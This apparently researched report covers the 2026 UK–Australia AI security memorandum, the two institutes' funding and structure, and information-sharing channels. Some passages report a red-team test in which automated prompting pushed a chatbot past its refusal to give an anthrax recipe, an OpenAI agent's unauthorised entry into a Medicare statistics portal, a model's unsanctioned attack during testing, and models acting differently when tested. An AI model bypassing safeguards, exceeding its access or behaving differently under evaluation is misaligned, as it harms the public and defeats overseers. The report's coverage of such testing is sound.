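# The UK–Australia partnership on AI security and the new Australian AI Safety Institute

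## What the UK and Australia agreed in May 2026

On 25 May 2026 the United Kingdom and Australia signed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety and security. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for AI and online safety, and Andrew Charlton, Australia's assistant minister for science, technology and the digital economy, signed it in Canberra. The agreement links two government research bodies: the UK AI Security Institute, which dates from 2023, and the Australian AI Safety Institute, which Australia was still setting up. They are to share findings about the most capable AI systems, do research together, and work on good practice for testing those systems.

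The two governments described the deal slightly differently. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* said that the institutes would track how AI could help cyber-attackers and strengthen defences, and that the deal would make staff exchanges possible. In *Australia and UK partner to strengthen AI safety and security*, Charlton and Tim Ayres, Australia's minister for industry and innovation and for science, mentioned neither cyber-attacks nor staff exchanges. They gave more prominence to supporting the international network of institutes to which both countries belong. The two accounts differ in emphasis and do not conflict, but anyone who later assesses whether the partnership kept its promises will need to know that British and Australian ministers presented those promises slightly differently.

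### Four terms

A memorandum of understanding is a written statement of what governments or organisations intend to do together, and normally has no legal force. Consistent with this, the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) lists what the two countries "aim to" do.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *UK and Australia Announce Memorandum of Understanding on AI Security* (2026), a note on the deal by the law firm Hunton, defines the term in much the same way. The models that meet this definition change every few months, so the two institutes' agreement to study "frontier AI" covers a changing set of models. When the ministers met in Canberra, the UK institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. By the end of September,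 it was publishing results on GPT-6 Astra.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a safeguard test in which four of the UK institute's experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon. When it refused, they ran an algorithm that sent it thousands of automated questions and prompts, until the chatbot produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The institute passes such results to the model's developer, which tries to fix the weakness. To test capability, evaluators might give a model access to a simulated company network and count how many steps of an attack it completes. The institute also studies behaviour, including whether models recognise a test and act differently because of it.

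An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions, such as browsing or running code, with limited supervision. On 18 June 2026, less than four weeks after the signing, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September, according to *Australia thành lập cơ quan quản lý an toàn AI*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Quảng Ninh.

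### What an institute can and cannot do

An AI safety or security institute is more like a laboratory than a regulator, which enforces rules and can punish companies that break them. The institute tests models, studies risks, and reports to ministers, companies and sometimes the public. At its launch, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as "technical organisations".

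The UK's AI Security Institute has no regulatory power. The New York Times also reported that its researchers do not receive information about how companies train their leading models. The institute claims "privileged access" to developers' approaches, which is hard to reconcile with that report unless the access excludes training details. Any such access depends on the companies' consent.

British politicians disagree about whether that is enough. In a 2026 House of Commons exchange, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister argued that existing rules cover AI at the point of use and that voluntary requirements add to them. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, answered that the institute's pre-release analysis had not stopped the chatbot Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. Her example concerns the institute's powers more than the quality of its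 testing, because the institute could not have blocked the release even if an evaluation had caught the problem.

In November 2026, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced plans for a body that could fine AI companies for breaking safety rules. The Australian institute would supply that body with technical expertise, according to Arab 48's *اختراق نفّذه وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يدفع أستراليا إلى تشديد قواعد السلامة* (2026), an Arabic-language report that draws on the Associated Press. This is roughly the role lawyers had expected. Lundie (2025) wrote in *Australia To Establish AI Safety Institute* that the institute would work alongside existing regulators and strengthen their ability to test AI systems.

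### The two institutes

The UK institute grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the speed of AI development had surprised even them. He announced the institute that November at an international summit at Bletchley Park. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government in March 2026, called it the world's first state-backed organisation of its kind (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It tests models before and after release, funds outside research, and releases much of its testing software for free, including the widely used toolkit Inspect. By July 2026 it had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and had over 100 technical staff, according to the annual report of DSIT (2026), then its parent department.

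The UK institute was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Peter Kyle, then the secretary of state responsible, announced the change to "Security" at the Munich Security Conference and explained it ten days later in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which other government programmes were addressing. Its remit still included dangers that might come from the models themselves, as well as from people misusing them.

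The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) is critical of the change. It takes the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence and national security, where such systems bring serious risks. That reading goes further than Kyle's letter, which says the laboratory would help assess what advanced AI could do in sensitive areas of science. But the change of name did mark a narrowing of scope, which bears on the UK–Australia partnership because Australia chose "Safety" when it named its own institute nine months later.

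The AI Security Institute puts its funding at £66 million per financial year, with priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* put the institute's share of the June 2025 spending settlement at £240 million. In October 2026 the government promised £120 million more for testing, research and technical standards. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not break this down by year, so it is not clear how far the annual figure will rise. These are large sums for this kind of work, since the institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. But AI companies pay far more than the UK institute, where salaries below the senior leadership reach at most £145,000. Many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages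 from those companies.

Since the signing, the institute has also moved to a different department. In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and gave responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the British government, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The Australians have dealt with the same minister throughout, because Narayan, who had signed in Canberra as a junior minister, kept responsibility for AI and was promoted to cabinet level. Akin's *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister* (2026) dates the promotion to 20 July.

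The Australian Government announced its institute on 25 November 2025, the date of EIN Presswire's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government’s AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025), and was still establishing it when Charlton signed. ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* calls the institute "newly-created", and The New York Times wrote that Australia had opened its centre that year. The Australian Government's account is more reliable, and on the day of the signing it described the institute as "currently being established".

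### The Network

The UK and Australia were already working together in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. At a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the new name was meant to reflect the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. In practice, the change put the science of testing at the centre and dropped the word "safety", as the UK had done with its own institute. The UK became the Network's coordinator.

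The Network's main product so far is a guide to good practice, which it completed in July 2026 around a meeting in Seoul. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guide as advice for independent evaluators. It covers how to define a test's purpose, make results comparable, draw out a model's full ability, and keep proper logs. The members plan to turn to AI agents next. This work overlaps a good deal with what the UK and Australia promised each other in May, so it would be hard to tell whether a shared testing standard came from the bilateral agreement or would have appeared anyway.

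### Why the two governments acted in May 2026

The British government explained the agreement as an urgent response to AI hacking. In April, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release, fearing that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The UK's AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic's announcement. In May, the institute reported that the length of hacking task a frontier model could complete alone was doubling every few months, and the government cited this research when it announced the agreement. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that the simulated company networks in its tests had no defenders and that the results do not show how models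 would fare against well-protected systems, but the government's announcement omitted these limits.

The deal had clear appeal for Australia. It had no comparable body of its own in operation, and the UK institute had just examined a model that no other foreign government could test. Charlton gave more general reasons, citing cooperation between democracies and the need to keep pace with rapid technological change. He and Ayres also tied the deal to the National AI Plan, the government's overall AI strategy.

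The cyber findings probably explain the tone of the announcement better than the existence of the agreement, which had been in the making for some time. Jade Leung, the UK institute's chief technology officer, travelled to Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders. Charlton was scheduled to meet a British counterpart at the AI summit in India in February 2026, according to NDTV's *Australia To Promote National AI Plan At India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). The UK institute also regularly makes such agreements. It announced partnerships with French and American bodies in early 2024, has one with Singapore, and issued a joint statement with Germany five weeks after the Australian agreement. According to the AI Security Institute's summary, the American agreement covered joint tests and shared access to models. Neither the British nor the Australian government's public account of their agreement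 mentions shared access.

The UK and Australia had already signed a memorandum that touched on AI, as part of their work on online safety and security. Michelle Donelan, then the UK science secretary, and Michelle Rowland, then Australia's communications minister, signed it in London on 20 February 2024. The memorandum, which the UK government published in full as *UK-Australia cooperation in online safety and security* (2024), covers many harms, including child sexual exploitation, scams, terrorist content and disinformation. It lists AI as one of several new technologies that might make those harms worse. The two governments agreed to hold an annual policy dialogue and to bring their regulators and police forces closer together, but the memorandum explicitly creates no legally binding rights or obligations. ITPro treats the 2026 agreement as building on this one. It does so in spirit, but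 it focuses on what AI models can do rather than what people encounter online, and it mainly involves researchers rather than regulators.

### Timeline, November 2025 to November 2026

- 25 November 2025: Australia announces that it will establish an AI Safety Institute.
- 9 December 2025: The UK government announces the Network's new name and its own role as coordinator.
- February 2026: Charlton travels to the AI Impact Summit in India.
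- April 2026: The UK institute tests Claude Mythos Preview and publishes its cyber findings.
- 25 May 2026: Narayan and Charlton sign the agreement in Canberra.
- June 2026: Australian researchers and companies lose access to the most advanced models under US export controls, according to the Australian Academy of Science's *To make AI work for Australia’s interests*.
- 18 June 2026: An OpenAI agent enters the Medicare statistics portal without permission.
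- 30 June 2026: The UK and Germany publish a joint statement on advanced AI.
- July 2026: Albanese announces an Office of AI and national AI standards.
- 20 July 2026: Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister.
- 22 July 2026: The UK government announces the institute's move to the Cabinet Office.
- 23 July 2026: The UK institute reports that the Network has completed its first guide to good practice.
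- September 2026: OpenAI tells the Australian government about the June intrusion.
- 23 October 2026: The UK institute publishes an investigation into an unsanctioned attack by an AI model during its own testing.
- 24 October 2026: The UK government promises the institute a further £120 million.
- 10 November 2026: Albanese announces plans for an Australian AI safety regulator.

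## What the agreement commits each side to do

The two governments have described the agreement in several official statements, but neither seems to have published the text. To work out what each side promised, readers have to rely on those statements and on a similar memorandum between Australia and Canada, which is public in full.

### The official accounts

The Australian overview, the Australian ministers' release and the UK release all appeared on 25 May 2026. The Australian Government's *Joint Statement from UK and Australia on the Australia-UK Ministerial Consultations (AUKMIN)* (2026) described the agreement more briefly, in one paragraph, on 11 June, after the two countries' foreign and defence ministers met in London.

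| Subject | Australian Government overview; Ayres and Charlton | UK government release | Australian Government, joint statement of June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Share information and expertise on emerging capabilities and risks | Share insights on frontier AI; track its uses in cyber-attack and cyber-defence | Cooperate on emerging risks |
| Testing | Share best practices | Develop international best practice together | Cooperate on testing and evaluation methods |
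| Research | Conduct joint research on measuring, testing and managing risks | Carry out research into emerging risks and share findings | Cooperate on safety and security science |
| The Network | Support its work | Background only | No mention |
| Staff exchanges | No mention | The agreement will "open the door" to them | No mention |

The Australian wording is more demanding on research. Australian ministers promised joint work, whereas two institutes that worked separately and swapped papers would satisfy the British version. The British wording is more demanding on testing, because it expects the institutes to develop good practice together, while the Australians mention only sharing it. A reviewer could judge the same record differently depending on which government's account they used.

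The British phrase about staff gives permission but sets no number, date or length of stay. The Australian phrase "emerging AI capabilities and risks" is broad enough to include cyber-attacks, so they are probably not excluded even though they are not named. The Australian accounts also differ in tone. In the overview the two countries "aim to" do these things, while Ayres and Charlton wrote that they "will collaborate". The difference has no legal effect if the agreement is non-binding, but ministers may find "will" harder to defend if little happens.

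None of these accounts includes a promise by the governments of access to a model, a joint test of a particular system, a warning within a set time, or money.

The AI paragraph in the June statement comes under economic resilience, straight after critical minerals. State-backed cyber-attacks have their own part much earlier, where the ministers promised to exchange more information and analysis. If Britain discovered that a hostile state was using AI to hack, it could therefore share this with Australia under that promise, without invoking the agreement between the institutes.

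### The unpublished text

A signed text exists, since the Department of Industry, Science and Resources published a photograph of Narayan and Charlton holding copies, but a web search finds only the overview and press coverage. The Australian ministers may have treated the British memorandum differently from the Canadian one. Their announcement of the Canadian memorandum invited readers to read it "in full", while the British announcement offered "further information".

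The two countries were more open about their 2024 memorandum on online safety. The British government published it in full, and the Australian Government's *Australia and the United Kingdom join forces to advance online safety* directed readers to a publication page for it.

The summaries leave out most of what an official would need to use the agreement: who is in charge on each side, whether there are deadlines, how each institute must treat the other's confidential material, who pays, and how either country can leave. Because the summaries give no dates, an outside reviewer cannot use them to check whether the work is on schedule. Anyone may ask either government for the text under freedom of information law, but officials in both countries can withhold papers whose release would damage relations with another state.

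### The Australia–Canada memorandum

The closest agreement available in full is the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada*, published on 5 March 2026. It involves the same Australian institute and predates the British agreement by less than three months.

Some of the Canadian memorandum's language recurs in Australian descriptions of the British deal. The department called that deal a "framework for technical cooperation", a phrase from the memorandum's purpose clause, and Ayres and Charlton used almost all of its opening line about "responsible development, deployment, governance and use" of AI. Australian officials may well have based both documents on the same draft.

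Parts of the memorandum also appear to be Canadian in origin. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026) describes a deal with a very similar list of activities, including the same wording about exchanging information on "technologies, risks, methodologies, tools and evaluations". Both lists include synthetic content (material AI has generated or heavily altered, such as deepfakes), but no official account of the British agreement mentions it. The British terms may differ in other ways, especially on sensitive information, because the UK institute concentrates on security risks. The Canadian memorandum therefore doesn't establish what Australia agreed with Britain, though it shows what kinds of clause Australia was willing to accept that spring.

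Cooperation under the memorandum "may include" exchanging information and talent, supporting common guidelines for evaluation, and researching measurement and safeguards together, so every item is optional. The firmer clauses are administrative. Within 30 days of the memorandum taking effect, each side is to name the bodies and officials in charge and notify the other in writing. Within 180 days, the two sides are to develop a joint workplan. If the departments published the results, an outsider could check these two steps more easily than anything else in the memorandum.

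The deadlines run from the date of the last signature, which is unclear. If that was 5 March, the contact points were due on 4 April and the workplan on 1 September 2026. According to the Australian Government's *Australia and Canada partner on safe and trustworthy AI*, Charlton signed at the AI summit in India, which took place in February. But the published text ends with the names of two officials, Helen Wilson for Australia and Samir Chhabra for Canada. If the last signature dates from February, the workplan was due in August.

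Either way, the deadline for the workplan has passed. The Australian government's pages on the memorandum don't include one, but the clause does not require publication, so the departments may have written it on time without publishing it. If the British agreement has the same deadlines, its contact points were due on 24 June 2026 and its workplan on 21 November 2026.

**Classified information.** The memorandum "does not authorise" the two governments to share classified information, but it does not ban them from doing so under another arrangement. A separate clause lets them make further arrangements for exchanging information.

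**Confidential information.** Each side should treat as confidential whatever the other supplies for the joint work, including what people say in meetings. The protection is fairly weak. A recipient that intends to disclose material to a third party must "seek to provide reasonable notice" to the supplier and tell the third party that the material is confidential, but the supplier has no explicit veto. The protection also doesn't cover information that is already public, that the recipient already held or properly obtained elsewhere, or that it can show it worked out for itself. The clause is subject to each country's laws, presumably including those on freedom of information.

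The participants do not intend to share information about identifiable people. They are to consult each other before publicising joint activities, and to settle any intellectual property questions in separate documents, such as licences or non-disclosure agreements.

Each side bears its own costs, and neither can expect the other to spend more. The memorandum creates no legally binding rights or obligations, and the two sides will settle disputes by talking, without going to a court or any other third party. It has no end date. The two sides can amend it at any time by written consent, and either can end it with at least six months' written notice. The notice period is also unenforceable, but it would give researchers time to finish or hand over joint work.

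### Binding or not, public or not, funded or not

A non-binding memorandum is quick to make and easy to change. A treaty would have to go before both parliaments, and by the time it came into force, the models that prompted it might be several generations old. But a binding agreement would offer more protection against a change of minister or priorities, which matters here because the British government broke up the UK institute's parent department within two months of the signing.

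Even so, a treaty would probably add little, because neither government controls the models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that only legislation could end the UK institute's dependence on companies' consent. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them, and the institute regained access after 17 days. A British duty to share findings with Australia would have produced nothing on any model that the institute could not test. Domestic law on access to models would matter more than the legal status of the agreement.

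The argument for publishing the terms is that legislators and researchers could check them, and staff in both institutes would know what they may ask for. Ministers do have reasons to keep the work itself secret. In a January 2026 written answer carried by Parallel Parliament, Narayan was asked which companies had given the UK institute early access. He declined to give a "running commentary" on models under test, citing "commercial and security sensitivities". Those sensitivities justify withholding some findings and perhaps parts of a workplan, but not a general framework. Australia's publication of the Canadian memorandum suggests that such a document need not contain anything sensitive.

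An agreement without funding commitments is also easier to sign, since neither finance ministry has to approve new spending. But each side then contributes only what it can already afford.

AAP's *AI on a budget* reports that a Senate committee heard the Australian institute will operate on a fraction of the funding of similar bodies overseas. Ayres defended its capability at the same hearing. Governments can also fund a specific project and leave the general agreement without a budget. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* describes one such project, a research fund of over £15 million led by the UK institute and backed by the Canadian institute, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, among others. Unlike a memorandum alone, such a fund offers money that researchers can apply for.

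### Five Eyes channels and the UK–Canada renewal

Britain and Canada treated secret information differently when they renewed their own AI partnership on 13 October 2026, during a visit to London by Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2026). Under the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments will improve how they share information, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". Five Eyes is the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

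The UK–Canada renewal is also more specific than the public accounts of the Australian agreement in other ways. Britain and Canada plan to hold regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, risks and testing methods, work on compatible security standards, and share lessons on making their societies more resilient. However, they have agreed only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The Cabinet Office's account is itself a summary, and the word "appropriate" lets officials decide which reports go through the intelligence partnership.

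Secure channels matter because the details most useful to a defender, such as a working attack or a method of defeating a model's safeguards, would also help an attacker. Without them, the institutes might share little beyond what they would be willing to publish. But classification also hinders scientific work, because fewer staff can read the material, outside researchers cannot check it, and the institutes cannot freely discuss it with Network members outside Five Eyes, such as Japan, France and Kenya.

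The Australian accounts do not mention Five Eyes, but Australia is a member regardless of its agreement with Britain, and the Five Eyes cyber security arm had already issued a joint call in June 2026 for organisations to act on AI-related cyber risk. Secret findings could therefore still reach Australia. It is unclear whether they would reach the Australian institute, which sits in an industry department, or only the intelligence agencies.

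The timing may explain some of the difference. The Canadian renewal built on a partnership from May 2024, and it came after Washington restricted British access to models and Albanese disclosed the intrusion into the Medicare portal, both in September. Britain and Australia signed before either event. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, which 10 Downing Street issued at the end of November, Burnham said he was opening up the UK institute's expertise to other countries. Australia might therefore get some of the same help without the agreement.

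### How a British finding might reach Canberra

The UK institute could test an unreleased model and find that it can break into well-defended computer networks. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of a few organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, according to the proceedings on Westminster Brief.

The developer's confidentiality terms are probably the first obstacle. The institute tests models under voluntary agreements, and a company that gives it access to an unreleased model is likely to restrict what the institute passes on. This is an inference, since the official accounts of the UK–Australia agreement do not explain what developers allow. Companies have good reason to be careful. Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* describes work by the Royal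 United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, on the risks of giving outside evaluators access to models, including leaks of intellectual property and exploitation by state-backed hackers. Sharing a detailed finding with more recipients creates more places from which it could leak, and the notice provision in the Canadian memorandum would not reassure a company much.

The developer can also deal directly with the Australian government. Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders* reports that Anthropic briefed Australian government agencies after announcing Mythos Preview in April, but did not give them the model. In June, it extended access to Australian security agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. Neither step needed an agreement between the two institutes.

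If the developer consents, British officials still have to decide whether the finding is classified. Narayan told Parliament, in an answer carried by Parallel Parliament, that the UK institute works with the national security community. Officials could therefore realistically classify a working attack on important networks. If the British agreement follows the Canadian wording, it would not authorise them to send the classified version. They could instead use an intelligence channel, probably to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber and signals intelligence agency. Whether the Australian institute then saw the report would depend on its staff's security clearances and any conditions Britain attached. Much of this is inference, because neither government's account of the agreement describes how classified findings would be shared.

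National law applies at every stage. The Canadian memorandum makes all exchanges subject to domestic law, and any British equivalent would almost certainly do the same. American law also matters when the model is American. Earlier in 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. It is unclear whether such a restriction would cover a British test result. A one-line warning seems less likely to be covered than attack code or technical details of the model.

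Washington could also object without using the law. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, a US official said the government made the September request because it wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. The same reasoning would apply to a detailed British report sent to a third country.

A short warning therefore has the best chance of reaching the Australian government before a model's release, either through intelligence channels or from the developer. The full result may not reach it until the UK institute publishes it for everyone, as happened with Mythos Preview. In *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), which quotes Liz Kendall, then the UK technology secretary, Reuters reported that many countries wanted to learn from that evaluation.

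The agreement could be more useful for sharing the test itself. If the UK institute designed the simulated network and the scoring method, it should be able to send them to Australia without revealing anything about the unreleased model, provided they are not classified and contain none of the developer's secrets. Australian researchers could then run the same test as soon as they had access to the model.

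## Setting up the Australian institute

The Australian institute needs its own specialists and computers to run a borrowed British test, and it was still recruiting when Charlton signed the agreement. The government had promised an institute two years earlier, when Australia signed the Seoul Declaration at an AI summit in South Korea in May 2024. Australia then joined the Network without one. Ayres and Charlton announced the institute at a press conference on 25 November 2025 (*Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*, Ayres, 2025). Ayres expected it to be "up and running early in 2026" and said it would have enough money to do its job properly, but he would not give a figure.

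### The decision against a single AI Act

The government had earlier been preparing stronger measures. Ayres's predecessor, Ed Husic, spent 12 months consulting industry about AI laws, and in January 2025 he said mandatory rules were in their final stages. Ayres (2025) said in *Interview with Sabra Lane, ABC AM* that he was building on Husic's work, but the government dropped the mandatory rules.

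The National AI Plan, which the government released on 2 December 2025, relied on existing laws instead. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources explains in the plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, that each regulator deals with AI in its own field and reports gaps in the law to the institute. The medicines regulator, for example, remains responsible for AI in medical devices. The institute gives technical advice and monitors both upstream risks, which come from what a model can do and how its developers built and trained it, and downstream harms, which people suffer when someone uses an AI system.

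The government also dropped a plan for a permanent panel of independent advisers from industry, academia and civil society. It had earmarked A$21.6 million in the 2024–25 budget for the panel and for reshaping the National AI Centre, which helps businesses adopt AI. The decision came out in written answers to senators, according to Startup Daily's *Albanese government scraps AI advisory board plan* (2025).

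Charlton argued against a single AI regulator because the technology would be in "every single part of our economy", as MLex's *Australians want safe AI they can trust, minister says* (2026) reported. In his July 2026 speech *AI Safety Forum*, he added that regulators who already understood their sectors could apply rules faster. This is persuasive for a faulty diagnostic tool or an unfair welfare decision. It is less persuasive for a general-purpose model that can break into computer networks, because that danger exists before anyone puts the model into a regulated product. The Australian Academy of Science had supported both mandatory rules and an economy-wide AI Act in 2024. The government has since moved some way in that direction, first by planning to legislate AI standards and then, in November 2026, by proposing a safety regulator, as iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reported.

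### From announcement to opening

Officials had a timetable ready when the ministers made their announcement. *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026), their brief to Ayres that the department later released under freedom of information law, shows that the department already had the beginnings of a monitoring function and a team for international work. The rest depended on hiring staff and buying computer systems, and officials expected the summer holidays to slow both. They planned to have in-house testing of frontier models working by 30 April 2026. The risks they listed included too few applicants and delays in buying equipment.

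By February 2026 the design was clearer. In a second brief, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources told Charlton that the institute would be a branch of its Technology and Digital Policy Division, with four teams:

- Emerging AI Risks would track new developments, upstream risks and downstream harms.
- Technical AI Safety Evaluation would test advanced systems and do related research.
- AI Risk Advisory would advise agencies and regulators, and deal with outside experts and the intelligence community.
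- AI Regulatory Engagement would handle requests from other public bodies and track what they did about the risks.

Only one of the four would do hands-on testing. The officials also wrote that the institute would have no statutory powers and was "not a compliance or enforcement body". This was less clear in the November announcement, *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, in which Ayres and Charlton (2025) promised that the institute would have the capability "to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law". A week later, the National AI Plan gave it the weaker task of supporting regulators who ensure compliance.

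The Department of Industry, Science and Resources recruited for the institute through the ordinary public service process. It advertised for a general manager with experience in the technical side of AI safety, including testing frontier models. It also sought a head of research and testing who had led experiments on frontier systems, and suggested that five years of rigorous research would normally provide the skills. In April 2026 the department held information sessions for unions, industry groups, community advocates and other non-governmental organisations.

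Kate Conroy started as general manager in May. ABC News reported her appointment, citing two unnamed sources, before the department confirmed it. Conroy is a philosopher who has spent much of her career on the ethics of AI in government and the armed forces. She was chief scientist of a defence research centre on autonomous systems, then worked on rules for assessing AI risks in the Queensland government. She also co-wrote a framework for government use of AI that became the national standard in 2024. Her biography at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) lists a doctorate from Rutgers University and earlier study of the philosophy and psychology of statistics. As a reservist, she remains the air force's lead on responsible AI, according to Daily Nous' *Philosopher to Head Australian Government's AI Safety Institute*.

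The institute became operational on 2 June 2026. The date comes from Digital Watch's *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption*, a secondary account of a speech Charlton gave at a business summit in Canberra. It is consistent with the fact that, in the last week of May, the department was still promising that the institute would open "soon". The institute opened eight days after the agreement was signed and about a month after the date officials had set for in-house testing.

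In July, Charlton gave the fullest account so far of the institute's work. He said it had been testing frontier models "with technical partners" since its first month of operations. Professor Paul Salmon, whom he called a leading international expert, was to start that month as Safety Science Research Lead. Charlton did not say whether this was the research and testing job the department had advertised under another title. Other members of the team had worked at the UK institute and at Google DeepMind, which should make it easier to adopt British methods. The institute also had two research projects under way, with the science agency CSIRO and with the Gradient Institute, a research organisation.

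Charlton gave no test results in the speech and did not name the models tested or the partners involved. A news report on it, Dudley-Nicholson and Garbutt-Young's *'Deceiving' AI tech to be expanded in Australia*, attributed the work only to "government agencies". It is therefore hard to tell how much of the in-house capability planned for April existed by July.

The size of the staff is also unclear. Lane asked Ayres in November 2025 how many people would work at the institute, but he did not answer. In late May, ABC News called Conroy the institute's first confirmed member, and a few days later Ayres told senators that recruitment was continuing. The government does not seem to have published a headcount since. The budget suggests a rough upper limit of about 30 people, less than a third of the UK institute's technical staff. This assumes that each employee would cost A$250,000 a year,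 including office and other overheads, and that an average year's funding would all go to staff, leaving nothing for computing.

### Goals and partners

The Australian AI Safety Institute's *About us* page lists three goals: to analyse and test new AI models and applications, to help regulators and agencies respond to new risks and harms, and to shape the development, use and international governance of AI in Australia's interests. The institute does not advise the public directly; the National AI Centre turns its findings into guidance for businesses and the public.

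The institute names two technical partners, the Australian Signals Directorate and CSIRO. The Signals Directorate knows how attackers break into networks and can handle classified material, so it is well suited to cyber tests. CSIRO brings a larger research workforce than a small branch could employ. The institute also works under memorandums of understanding with AI developers and takes part in the Network.

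### The budget

The government funded the institute in its mid-year budget update of December 2025. Most sources give the amount as A$29.9 million over four years, or about A$7.5 million a year. The department's brief gives A$29.8 million, and one academic's article gives A$29.4 million.

AAP put the 2025–26 share of the funding at A$3.5 million, which leaves about A$8.8 million for each of the next three years. The department's brief shows A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30. Without a further decision, the institute's funding would fall by about 10 per cent just as its first long projects matured, and inflation would make the real cut larger.

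The funding does not seem to have increased since. AAP reported the same total in June 2026, after the 2026–27 budget. In July, in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (2026), University of Sydney law professor Kimberlee Weatherall was still asking whether the original sum was enough, and she compared it with the funding of other institutes. The table gives those figures per year. It converts the UK institute's own figure at about A$1.92 to the pound, the rate implied by Weatherall's conversion of the British spending settlement.

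| Institute | Published funding | Approximate A$ a year |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | A$29.9 million over four years | 7.5 million |
| Canada | A$50 million over five years | 10 million |
| Singapore | A$11 million a year | 11 million |
| United Kingdom | £66 million a year | 126 million |

The UK institute therefore has about 17 times as much money. Britain has around two and a half times Australia's population, so it spends between six and seven times as much per person. The gap in testing capacity may be somewhat smaller, because part of the British money goes to outside researchers and the Australian figure leaves out whatever the Signals Directorate and CSIRO spend on joint work. But the £120 million that Britain promised its institute in October 2026 is alone worth more than seven times the Australian institute's four-year budget. Australia's funding is at the low end but not far behind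 Canada's and Singapore's, while Britain's is unusually high.

Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, has called for much more funding. In *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, published in Pearls and Irritations, Chaney (2026) suggested A$100 million a year, about 14 cents in every A$1,000 of federal spending. She argued that the UK institute gets early access to new models because of its funding, and doubted that an underfunded Australian institute could have contributed much to testing Mythos even if Anthropic had invited it. Her second point is stronger than her first. Money pays for the expertise that makes an evaluator useful to a developer, but the UK institute also had an early start and a prime minister who had dealt with the companies personally, so Australia could match its budget and still not get the same access.

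Specialists tend to agree with Chaney that the sum is too small. In a January 2026 survey of 139 AI safety professionals by the think tank Good Ancestors, which Failure First cites, 77 per cent recommended at least A$25 million a year. People who work in a field usually favour spending more on it, so the survey is weak evidence of how much is needed. Henry Fraser, of the law school at Queensland University of Technology, argued more specifically that the budget does not match the range of work the government expects. Ayres called the sum a "substantial investment" when senators questioned him, and said the institute's capability would grow over time.

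### Inside the department or independent

Cam Wilson, the journalist who broke the news of Conroy's appointment, has criticised the institute's position as well as its budget. In his newsletter article *Meet the philosopher tasked with keeping Australians safe from AI*, he complained that a body inside government with "no real powers" was supposed to take on an enormous task. He considered Conroy very qualified, but thought that choosing her over someone from industry or with deep technical expertise showed what the government wanted from the role.

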